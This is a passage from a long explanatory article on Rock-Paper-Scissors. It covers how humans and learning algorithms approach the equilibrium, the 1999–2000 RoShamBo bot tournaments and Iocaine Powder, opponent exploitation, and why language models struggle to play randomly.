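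If professionals do have a general skill at randomising, they should be able to use it in an unfamiliar game. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2008) reported that Spanish professional footballers who played simple card games in a laboratory came close to the equilibrium frequencies, with little dependence between choices, while students did worse. But Wooders (2010) reanalysed the data and found that professionals who had played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. Their totals came out closer to the equilibrium frequencies than independent draws normally would, and by this measure the students were closer to random.

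Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010) ran similar games with American professional footballers, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students. None of the four groups came close to equilibrium play. The researchers also tested professionals against programmed opponents and questioned them afterwards, and concluded that the professionals probably could not transfer their skill from a familiar setting to the laboratory.

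## Why learning algorithms circle the equilibrium

A computer program can easily draw independent random numbers, so it need not share the human habit of switching too often. But a program that learns by playing must still learn to choose each move a third of the time, and simple learning rules have trouble doing this. They adjust towards whatever earns the most against the opponent's current play, and some single move always earns at least as much as any mix.

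Suppose Alice and Bob both throw 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Paper is the best response, so both gradually play it more often, cutting rock and scissors in the same proportion. Rock stays twice as common as scissors, so this shift can't take them through equal thirds. When they reach 1/3 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/6 scissors, scissors earn as much as paper. After that, scissors earn more, so both players shift towards scissors, and later towards rock. The student groups that Wang and colleagues studied cycled in the same direction.

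### Fictitious play

In 1949 George Brown proposed a method for solving games, now called fictitious play, which he published in 1951. Each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions as the opponent's mixed strategy and throws the best response to it.

The table shows two such players who both start with rock. Each move's score is the total points it would have won against all the opponent's earlier moves. If two moves tie for the best score, a player repeats their last move.

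| Round | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Both players throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | rock |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | paper |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | paper |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | scissors |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | scissors |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 2 | scissors |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | scissors |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | 2 | scissors |
| 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 | scissors |
| 11 | 3 | −5 | 2 | rock |
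| 12 | 3 | −4 | 1 | rock |

The runs of the same move last 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 rounds and so on. In the first 1,000 rounds, the players change their move only 26 times. An observer who always predicted a repeat would be right in 973 of the 999 rounds after the first.

The long-run frequency of each throw still approaches one third. After 10 rounds each player has thrown one rock, three papers and six scissors, a mix with an exploitability of 0.3. The exploitability of the overall frequencies is 0.027 after 976 rounds and 0.0026 after about 100,000. By then a single run of the same throw lasts about 770 rounds.

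Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The proof divides play into long stretches. If every move of both players is a best response at some point in a stretch, their scores cannot be far apart at the end of it. If some move is never a best response, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, and the theorem already holds for smaller games by induction from the trivial game in which each player has one move.

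The highest score in the table rises only when the players change moves, because they stay with the old move until the new one is strictly ahead. This delay slows convergence. The exploitability of the frequencies so far is the highest score divided by the number of rounds. If players could adjust continuously, they would switch at the exact moment of the tie and the highest score would never rise. The exploitability would then shrink in proportion to 1/*t* after time *t*, the rate that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits to Harris's 1998 work on continuous fictitious play. In the table it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*t*.

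The rule for ties also affects how fast the frequencies converge. If the players switch as soon as two moves tie, every run from the third onwards lasts exactly three rounds and the highest score stays at 1. The frequencies converge faster, but the players repeat the same nine-round loop for ever. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that when both players start alike, the 1/√*t* rate is the worst that any tie rule can produce in Rock-Paper-Scissors. It also shows that gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting probabilities in small steps, behaves much like fictitious play if its steps are large. Play jumps to a single move and then goes round the cycle in ever longer runs.

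In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it depended on breaking ties in the most harmful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten moves per player in which fictitious play converges more slowly than Karlin conjectured, even though no ties occur after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. They start from Rock-Paper-Scissors and repeatedly add moves that return the scores to roughly their earlier values after each long stretch of play. Halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but about 256 times as many in their game with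 76 moves.

Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games with many equilibria, the frequencies may not settle on one of them. Rock-Paper-Scissors doesn't have this problem because it has only one equilibrium.

### Replicator dynamics

Players using fictitious play always throw a single best move, while other learners keep a mixed strategy and shift its probabilities gradually. Replicator dynamics, which biologists also use to model evolution, is the standard continuous version. The probability of each move grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff.

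Suppose both players use the same mix, with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* for rock, paper and scissors. Their average payoff is then 0, and the rates of change are:

- rock: *r*(*s* − *p*)
- paper: *p*(*r* − *s*)
- scissors: *s*(*p* − *r*)

The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. For *r* × *p* × *s* this sum is (*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*) = 0, so the product never changes.

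The product of the three move probabilities is largest at the uniform mix, where it is 1/27, and is 0 whenever a move has probability 0. Every value in between corresponds to a closed loop around the uniform mix, and the players stay on the loop where they start. If they start at 50/25/25, the product is 1/32, so they never reach the uniform mix, and the probability of each move swings between about 19% and 50%.

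Each move's probability still averages exactly one third over a full lap. Rock ends the lap with the probability it started with, so its growth rate, *s* − *p*, must average 0. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average probability, and the same argument applied to paper's growth rate gives rock and scissors equal averages.

If the players start with different mixes, the product of all six probabilities stays constant. This is a special case of a theorem that Cheung restates in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* includes simulations of the game in which players who started near the equilibrium stayed near it, while those who started farther away swung much more widely.

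The uniform mix is therefore only neutrally stable. After a small disturbance, the players circle it at a new distance, without returning to it or drifting further away. With the payoffs used in the Zhejiang experiment, players who follow replicator dynamics spiral inwards when a win is worth more than 2 points and outwards when it is worth less. In the standard game a win is worth exactly 2 points, so even a small change to the learning rule can decide whether the players spiral inwards or outwards.

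Changing the payoffs for ties can make the motion chaotic, so that a tiny difference between two starting points grows until one path no longer helps predict the other. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who learn separately, with each tie giving one of them a small amount at the other's expense. When ties were worth nothing, as in the standard game, all the orbits were regular. When they were worth 0.25 points, three of the five starting points measured in detail led to chaos, and at 0.5 points four did. With standard payoffs, *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports chaos only when a third player joins and each of the three plays both of the others.

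The players' average payoff stays at its equilibrium level even when play is chaotic. Chaos may also protect them, because an opponent who can extrapolate a regular orbit can exploit it, as Sato and colleagues point out.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

Computer scientists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between what the best single move would have earned over the whole match and what the player earned. In the fictitious play table, both players tied all of the first ten rounds and earned 0. Playing Rock every round would have earned each of them 3 points, so each has a regret of 3, or 0.3 a round.

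Low regret guarantees that the average strategies of two players are close to equilibrium. Alice's regret per round is what a best response to Bob's average mix would earn, minus what she earned on average. Bob's is the same with the names exchanged. When we add the two, their actual earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum. This leaves

Alice's regret per round + Bob's regret per round = exploitability of Alice's average mix + exploitability of Bob's average mix.

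If both regrets per round shrink towards 0, both average mixes must approach equal thirds. The equation does not constrain the mix either player uses at a given moment.

Multiplicative weights is a widely used algorithm with low regret. After each round the player multiplies the probability of each move by

exp(*η* × the payoff of that move against the opponent's mix)

and then divides the three results by their total so that they sum to 1. The number *η* is the step size, which sets how strongly a single round affects the mix. Cheung gives a standard bound for small steps, by which regret per round is at most 2*η* plus an amount that shrinks as the match goes on. A player who knows the match will last *T* rounds can set *η* in proportion to 1/√*T*, and regret per round then also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*.

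Multiplicative weights approximates replicator dynamics in discrete steps, and the error always moves the players away from the equilibrium. When both players use the same mix, the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors are *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r*. These sum to 0, so the three multipliers have a product of 1. The average multiplier, weighted by the current probabilities, is above 1 unless the mix is uniform, because the payoffs average 0 under these weights and the exponential function raises the better moves by more than it lowers the worse ones. Each updated weight is divided by this average to make the probabilities sum to 1, so the product of the probabilities falls in every round and the players move to a wider loop.

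With a step size of *η* = 0.5, players close to the uniform mix circle it about once every 22 rounds, and their distance from it doubles about every 17 rounds. A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but does not stop it. With *η* = 0.05, the distance takes about 1,660 rounds to double.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward movement occurs in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which all moves have positive probability. It persists even when the players use different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung independently proved the result for fixed steps, and also showed that if such an equilibrium is the game's only one and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities will keep falling almost to zero and recovering forever.

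Players can spiral away from the equilibrium and still have low regret because the right step size depends on the length of the match. Over 10,000 rounds with *η* = 0.01, players who start near the uniform mix complete about nine laps while their distance from it grows by only about 18%. The laps largely average out, so their average strategy comes close to equal thirds even as their current strategy drifts away.

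### Making the strategy in use converge

A player could record the average of its past strategies and play that, which is easy with only three probabilities. But in a large game a neural network computes the strategy, and averaging the network's parameters is not the same as averaging the strategies it produces. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms whose latest strategy approaches equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence. Two changes to multiplicative weights achieve it in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

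An optimistic update replaces the latest payoff with twice the latest payoff minus the previous one, on the premise that the opponent's next change will resemble the last. This helps because the latest payoffs are always slightly out of date when the opponent is circling.

Regularisation gives a player an incentive to stay near a fixed reference strategy. One method subtracts *τ* × ln(current probability ÷ reference probability) from the payoff of each move, where *τ* sets the strength of the regularisation. This lowers the payoff of any move the player makes more often than in the reference strategy and raises the payoff of any move the player makes less often.

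Suppose both players start at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, with *η* = 0.5. Rock earns 0 against this mix, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. Multiplying the three shares by 1, 1.133 and 0.882 gives 0.500, 0.283 and 0.221. Dividing these by their total, 1.004, gives 49.8% rock, 28.2% paper and 22.0% scissors. Against this second mix, rock earns −0.062, paper 0.278 and scissors −0.216. The table shows the next update under each method, using equal thirds as the reference strategy and *τ* = 0.2. The last column is 27 × *r* × *p* × *s*, which is 1 at the uniform mix.

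| Method | Payoffs used (rock, paper, scissors) | Next mix | 27 × product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mix, before the update | | 49.8 / 28.2 / 22.0 | 0.834 |
| Plain | −0.062, 0.278, −0.216 | 48.1 / 32.3 / 19.6 | 0.823 |
| Optimistic | −0.125, 0.307, −0.182 | 46.9 / 33.0 / 20.1 | 0.840 |
| Regularised | −0.143, 0.312, −0.133 | 46.4 / 33.0 / 20.6 | 0.851 |

All three methods shift play from rock and scissors to paper. The optimistic player also gives up rock sooner, since rock's payoff has just fallen from 0 to −0.062 and will probably keep falling. This turns the outward step into an inward one. Close to the uniform mix, optimistic players halve their distance from it about every 14 rounds and regularised players about every 12. The regularisation needed depends on the step size, and with *η* = 0.5 a *τ* below about 0.085 would not stop the spiral.

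Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, were the first to prove that the strategy in use converges under optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. How fast it converges depends heavily on the game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a lower bound from the previous year, showing that the strategy in use can take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium even though the average strategy converges quickly.

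Convergence is slow when the equilibrium rarely uses some move. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, proved that the speed depends exponentially on 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. When the players' mixes come close to dropping a move, each optimistic correction becomes tiny. In one of their two-move examples, convergence was much slower with a 90/10 equilibrium than with a 50/50 one. Rock-Paper-Scissors is as favourable as a three-move game can be, because its equilibrium plays each move with probability 1/3, the highest possible value of *δ* with three moves. Success in this game is therefore weak evidence that an optimistic algorithm will do well in a larger one.

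Regularisation has a different drawback. Players converge to the equilibrium of a modified game, which matches the original equilibrium only if the reference strategy is already the equilibrium strategy. The two matched in the worked example because the reference was equal thirds. According to *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), players can still recover the original equilibrium by replacing the reference strategy in stages, provided that equilibrium gives every move positive probability.

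Suppose the reference is 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and *τ* is 0.2. The players settle at about 35.0% rock, 36.6% paper and 28.4% scissors. This mix has an exploitability of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the reference. The players then make this mix the new reference and settle at about 32.0% rock, 34.9% paper and 33.0% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.03. Each further stage removes about two thirds of the remaining distance to equal thirds.

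### Self-play in larger games

DeepMind used this staged procedure to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces and so have to bluff and play unpredictably. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a cycle of three steps. The program adjusts the rewards according to a reference strategy, applies replicator dynamics to the modified game until the strategy stops changing, and makes the result the next reference.

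DeepNash played against itself to learn how to set up and move its pieces, and it reached the level of human experts. It did not search ahead or build an explicit model of its opponent. The evidence that the method approaches an equilibrium in Stratego is empirical, because the game is far too large for us to check the equilibrium as we can in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Optimistic updates are also used beyond games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues list adversarial training and Nash learning from human feedback as examples. The latter trains language models on people's comparisons between answers, treating the choice of answers as a game. Cycles can occur there too, since people may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A.

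A recent success with a simpler method complicates the case for these techniques. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They used plain policy-gradient self-play, which raises the probability of actions that led to wins. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

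The agent played consistently better with a moving average of its recent network parameters than with the latest ones. Circling during training would explain this, but so could ordinary noise, which averaging also smooths out. Beating the best humans doesn't show that the agent is close to equilibrium, because its opponents may not have found the best response to it.

### Learners that output one best action

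The algorithms above can all reach equal thirds, either as an average over time or as the strategy in use. But some reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, cannot represent a mixed strategy. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, or state, and the trained player then takes the action with the highest value. This is enough when the environment does not adapt to the player, as with an opponent who has a fixed habit, because some plan with one fixed action per state is then optimal.

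A single round of Rock-Paper-Scissors has only one state, so a trained player of this type plays the same move every time and has an exploitability of 1. Adding earlier rounds to the state makes the player's moves look more varied, but an opponent with a copy of the program can still predict every one.

More accurate estimates do not help, because each move has an expected payoff of exactly 0 against the uniform mix, and three equal payoffs give no information about how often to throw each move. In practice, small errors make one estimate slightly higher than the others, and the player always throws that move.

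Designers can make such a player randomise by converting values into probabilities, for instance with a softmax rule, which gives higher-valued moves more weight and equally valued moves equal weight. In the standard game, each move is worth 0 in equilibrium, so softmax plays each a third of the time, which is correct only because the game treats its moves symmetrically. If a win with rock pays 2 points, each move is still worth 0 in equilibrium and softmax still gives equal thirds, but the equilibrium mix is now half paper. To play this version correctly, a learner has to store the probabilities themselves or work them out from the opponent's payoffs.

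## Playing to win against predictable opponents

If Bob throws rock in all 1,000 rounds of a match, Alice can win 1,000 points by throwing paper every time. If she plays safe with the uniform mix instead, she gains nothing from his mistakes and averages 0, as she would against a perfect opponent.

A player who uses the uniform mix against everyone, including predictable opponents, usually fails to win a tournament that adds up the points from every match. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all play each other and then play Dan, who always throws rock. Alice plays the uniform mix throughout and scores about 0. Bob and Carol draw with each other and take 1,000 points each from Dan. Alice finishes about 1,000 points behind them, even though nobody has beaten her.

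Bob and Carol took a risk to get those points. They had to throw paper more than a third of the time, and an opponent who expects paper can throw scissors. If Dan had thrown rock for 50 rounds only to set a trap, he could have started winning by switching to scissors in round 51.

### The RoShamBo competitions

Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, organised two tournaments for programs that play Rock-Paper-Scissors, also known as RoShamBo. They took place in September 1999 and July 2000, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. A program could use both players' earlier moves in the match, but not its opponent's identity or any data from previous matches.

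Billings added some deliberately weak programs to the field and told entrants in advance. He did not accept the uniform mix as an entry, and told programmers it was certain to finish in the middle of the rankings. "Drawing every match isn't going to cut it," he wrote. He scored the first contest in two ways. One added up the margins of all matches, which rewards large wins over weak opponents. The other repeatedly eliminated the lowest finishers, so that the strongest programs ended up playing each other.

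Before the contest, entrants argued online about how to exploit a program that is trying to exploit its opponent. Lee Daniel Crocker had written a program that played an obvious pattern for several turns, waited for the opponent to start beating it, and then threw whatever beat the opponent's reply. Jason Hutchens thought that a player would always lose more points while setting this trap than it won afterwards. David desJardins replied that this could not always be true, because for any opponent that does not play randomly, there is a strategy that wins more points than it loses.

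DesJardins was right, and the bait need not lose any points. One of Billings's sample programs, freqbot2, throws whatever beats the opponent's most common move so far. It opens with rock, so an opponent who knows the rule throws paper. Paper is now the opponent's most common move, so freqbot2 throws scissors and loses to rock. The opponent can work out every later throw in the same way and win all 1,000 rounds. In practice, the difficulty is finding out which rule the other program follows.

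Another entrant, Randolph Jones, expected the result to depend mostly on luck, because a program that does well against some opponents must do badly against others. Billings answered that a strong program would beat a large field almost regardless of who was in it. According to a write-up of the contest quoted by Boing Boing (2002), Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won all 25 runs of the open tournament and finished first in all six sets of 25 runs among the best programs.

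Repeating a tournament with the same entrants rules out lucky random numbers, but the result could still depend on which programs entered. The second competition is better evidence for Billings's claim, because Iocaine Powder came third against a new field whose programmers had had ten months to learn from the first contest. Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, won.

### How Iocaine Powder works

Iocaine is a poison in *The Princess Bride*, where two men try to outguess each other over which of two cups is safe to drink. The program reasons about its opponent in a similar way. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes the program's main parts.

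It starts with several simple ways of predicting a throw. One counts how often each move has appeared. Others use history matching, which finds an earlier point in the match where play was the same as in the latest throws and predicts the move that came next. Suppose Bob's throws so far are rock, scissors, scissors, paper, rock, paper, scissors, scissors. He followed his earlier pair of scissors with paper, so history matching predicts paper.

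History matching can use the opponent's moves alone or both players' moves together. According to the online essay *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice*, most intermediate and advanced programs do both, but an opponent who recognises history matching can easily exploit it. For example, Bob could repeat a sequence until Alice's program relies on it, then change the last move.

Iocaine Powder therefore turns each prediction into several possible replies, depending on how far ahead Bob is thinking:

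| Assumption about Bob | Bob throws | Alice throws |
|---|---|---|
| He continues his pattern | paper | scissors |
| He expects Alice to throw scissors | rock | paper |
| He expects Alice to throw paper | scissors | rock |

If Bob expects Alice to throw rock, he will throw paper, so she should throw scissors (top row). The game has only three moves, so these three replies cover every chain of "he thinks that I think".

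The program gets three more replies by applying the same prediction method to Alice's own record. If the method predicts that she will throw rock, an opponent who uses it will throw paper, so she should throw scissors. The other two replies again allow for an opponent who thinks further ahead. Each prediction method therefore produces six strategies.

Iocaine Powder tracks how well each strategy would have done in the match so far and plays the one with the best record. The scores show which assumption about how deeply Bob thinks has been working, so the program doesn't need a theory of his reasoning. If Bob starts to anticipate Alice's replies, her current strategy loses points and another overtakes it. Random guessing is also one of the strategies, so the program has a safe option when no prediction works.

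More layers of this reasoning add little. Jakob Mandelson's program Phasenbot came second in 1999. According to a comment in its source code, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Iocaine Powder* (2019), extra layers stopped being worthwhile after the first couple. If none of the basic predictions fits the opponent, the resulting play is "so subtle as to be effectively random". Nagorko instead improved on Iocaine Powder by giving Greenberg better methods of history matching.

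### A benchmark of 43 programs

Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 programs from the competitions, including Iocaine Powder, Greenberg and the deliberately weak ones, to test how well modern learning algorithms play. They used two measures, both in points per 1,000-round match:

- *Population return* is a player's average result against a randomly chosen program from the set.
- *Within-population exploitability* is the player's average loss to whichever program in the set does best against it.

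The overall score is the first measure minus the second. The table shows both measures for some of the original programs and some of the learners.

| Player | Average result | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (trained against the 43 programs) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201 | 46 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 165 | 16 |
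| Uniform mix | 0 | 1 |
| Regularised learning (the DeepNash method) | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |
| Q-learning, remembering one round | −531 | 995 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| AntiFlatBot | −648 | 999 |

The uniform mix finished 27th of 43 by average result, much as Billings had predicted. Its worst loss is slightly above 0 only because of chance. AntiFlatBot finished last, doing worse than always throwing rock. Its programmer designed it to exploit one particular opponent as much as possible, and it loses badly to almost any program that looks for patterns.

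The second measure understates how exploitable a program is, because it counts only losses to opponents in the set. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new learners to beat each program, a program's worst loss within the set averaged about three quarters of what the trained learners could win. An opponent with a copy of the program could win even more. Greenberg's worst loss to the other 42 programs was 4 points, but an opponent outside the set might win more.

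The learners that trained only against copies of themselves mostly did badly. DeepNash's method produced a player that was hard to exploit but won nothing from weak opponents, because the method is designed to find an equilibrium. Q-learning with a memory of one round lost almost as heavily as a player who always throws rock. With a memory of ten rounds, it did about as well as random play, probably because it had hardly ever seen the situation it was in (ten rounds can go about 3.5 billion ways) and not because it had learned to randomise.

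Algorithms that minimise regret did better because they adapt during the match. Without memory of the last round, they averaged between 48 and 67 points. When they learned separately for each of the nine ways the last round could have gone, their average rose to between 165 and 178. Using the last two rounds brought almost no further gain and increased their worst losses from 48–91 points to 100–155. There are then 81 situations to learn, with only about 12 rounds for each in a match. The best version instead chose among simple rules, such as throwing whatever beats the opponent's last move, and could test these rules in every round.

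Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, had no training in the game. The researchers gave the model the moves so far and asked it to guess the next one, and a program then played the move that would beat its guess. The largest version came fourth on the overall score, behind Greenberg, Iocaine Powder and Biopic. The smallest averaged 110 points but lost by 323 to the opponent it did worst against. The test did not require the model to randomise.

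PopRL came closest to the two winners. It trained partly against the 43 programs and partly against another learner of the same kind, which exploited it when it became predictable. However, its training had included every opponent in the test. The researchers measured this advantage using a related learner that trained without a second learner. That learner averaged about 220 points when it had trained against all the programs, but only 120 to 130 against ten programs left out of its training.

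A neural network trained on the play of 30 programs correctly predicted 56% of the throws in games between the other 13, which it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing. Programmers working separately had evidently used similar ideas. But none of the methods in the 2023 study matched the overall scores of the two hand-written programs from more than 20 years earlier.

### People and language models against bots

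People who play against programs like these usually lose. In the online discussion of the 1999 contest, Perry Friedman reported that only 16 of the 43 people who had played his program for 500 rounds had a positive score, even counting only each person's best run. One challenger led by 43 wins to 23 after 100 rounds, but was tied with the program at 105 wins each after 312.

Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul (2024) studied how people learn to predict an opponent. They had 411 people play 300-round games against one of 15 bots. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, gave four language models the same task. Each model played 20 games against every bot.

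Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The simplest cycled through the moves or reacted to the player's last throw. Two harder ones chose whether to repeat, upgrade or downgrade their last move based on whether they had just won, lost or tied. The most complex also took into account how they had changed their move the time before. The other eight were adaptive. They looked for patterns in the player's moves and threw whatever beat the move they predicted.

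A win paid 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, each one point less than in the Zhejiang experiment with *a* = 4. The uniform mix is still an equilibrium, but it now earns an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point a round against any opponent, so a player who finishes 300 rounds with 200 points has done no better than chance. A player who knew a fixed-rule bot's rule could average about 2.65 points a round, assuming the bot splits the throws that break its rule evenly between the other two moves.

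Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1, won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates against the bots whose patterns they could work out. The gap was largest against the two bots that reacted to wins, losses and ties, where people did little better than chance. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, did no better than people against those two, and its win rate fell as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had trouble using a long record of moves.

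No group beat the most complex fixed-rule bot. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would, while the other three models won slightly more often.

The language models received a full record of the game before every throw, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from memory rather than better reasoning about the opponent.

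To explain the results, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs. They used it to search for short programs that could predict each group's next throw. The researchers then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best ones.

| Group | What the fitted program tracks about the opponent | Does it also learn from moves the player did not make? |
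|---|---|---|
| People | how often each move appears | no |
| GPT OSS 120B | how often each move appears | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | which move follows each move | yes |
| GPT 5.1 | which move follows each pair of moves | yes |

Counting how often each move appears is useless against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but a table of which move follows which reveals the cycle within a few rounds. People still beat this bot, and another part of the program fitted to their play can explain how. This part learns how well each throw does after each combination of moves in the last round. It learns slowly because it updates only the throw the player made. If Alice plays rock and loses to paper, she could also work out that scissors would have won. The programs fitted to the language models do use this information.

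Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' success to their more detailed opponent models. That fits the cycling bots well, but only partly explains success against the two bots that react to results. Those two bots base their next throw on both players' last moves, and a table of the bot's own moves leaves out the player's. Learning from moves not made may matter more against them. Wang and colleagues also caution that these programs are hypotheses that predict behaviour and may not match what goes on inside a person or a model.

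None of the fitted programs accounts for an opponent who is also predicting the player's moves, a step that Iocaine Powder included in 1999. This omission may be why every group found the adaptive bots so hard to beat.

The models in this study date from 2025, and models had been improving quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play against simple bots over ten rounds. GPT-4 could exploit some patterns but did worse than people.

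### How much a player can safely risk

Ideally, Alice would exploit Bob's mistakes while still guaranteeing herself an average of at least 0 over the match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015), works out when this is possible, which is never the case in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Alice can lose on average even if she plays the uniform mix until she is ahead and then risks only her winnings. Suppose a match has two rounds. Alice plays the uniform mix in the first and, if she wins it, throws rock in the second. If Bob knows this, he throws paper after losing the first round and takes the point back. Alice then finishes with 0 after a first-round win, 0 on average after a tie and −1 on average after a loss, so she averages −1/3. She got ahead by luck, and she needed those leads to offset the matches in which she fell behind.

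Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution is to count only what the opponent gives away. After each round, Alice takes the average payoff of her mix against the move Bob actually made, subtracts the value of the game and adds the result to a budget. In the next round, she may use any mix whose exploitability is no larger than the budget. Her budget starts at 0, so she has to play the uniform mix. That mix averages 0 against every move, so her budget stays at 0 for the whole match, even if Bob always plays rock.

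Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent can make a mistake that loses points even against equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. Suppose the rules count a late throw as a loss. If Bob is late once while Alice is playing the uniform mix, her budget for risk rises to 1 point. She can then throw paper in the next round, because she can lose at most the point he gave her. Poker players can make many more such mistakes. Brockbank and Vul's version of Rock-Paper-Scissors has no gifts, since the uniform mix earns exactly 2/3 of a point against every move.

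In the standard game, Alice therefore has to accept some risk to win, but she can choose how much. The table shows her average payoff per round with three strategies.

| Alice's strategy | Bob always throws rock | Bob plays 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Bob plays his best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 2/3 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1/4 | −1 |

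Against the 50/25/25 player, always throwing paper wins 50% more on average than the mix of rock and paper, but it risks losing three times as much. If Alice thinks there is a chance *q* that Bob is setting a trap and will play his best response, the mix is worth trying when *q* is below 1/3. Always throwing paper is better than the mix only when *q* is below 1/9.

Alice can also limit her total loss. Several entrants in the 1999 contest suggested exploiting the opponent at first and switching to random play if that went badly. If Alice switches permanently to the uniform mix once she is 20 points behind, she will lose at most 20 points on average against any opponent, or 0.02 points a round over 1,000 rounds. If Bob throws rock every time, she can still win nearly all 1,000.

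## Why language models name the equilibrium and fail to play it

Language models can usually explain that each move should have probability one third. Yet when researchers start many separate games with the same model, it often plays the same move in most of them. Some models beat simple Rock-Paper-Scissors bots more often than people do, but this requires predicting the bot's moves well, and doesn't require the unpredictability needed to play the uniform mix.

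### From token scores to a move

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step a neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program called the sampler then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. Each token's probability is proportional to

exp(score ÷ *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting outside the network. Suppose the next token will be the move, and the network gives rock a score of 2, paper 1 and scissors 0.

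| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The sampler draws each word at random, but with probabilities set by the network's scores, which need not match the mix the model would recommend. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, but no temperature makes them equal unless the scores are equal. A model that answers with a single word therefore plays the uniform mix only if its network happens to score the three moves equally.

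Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may choose a move well before they state it. The overall probability of rock is an average over all the reasoning the model might write. Once the text reads "so I'll go with rock", rock is almost certain to follow, and sampling the answer adds little randomness. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that reasoning models typically settle on an answer at one step, after which further hedging and checking barely change the answer's probability. A model could still play the equilibrium if a third of its reasoning texts led to each move, but nothing in the sampling process makes them divide evenly.

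### Twenty models, a hundred games each

In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to work out the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors and then choose a move. Each model played 100 games at temperature 1, with a new session for each game. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are an earlier generation than those of late 2026.

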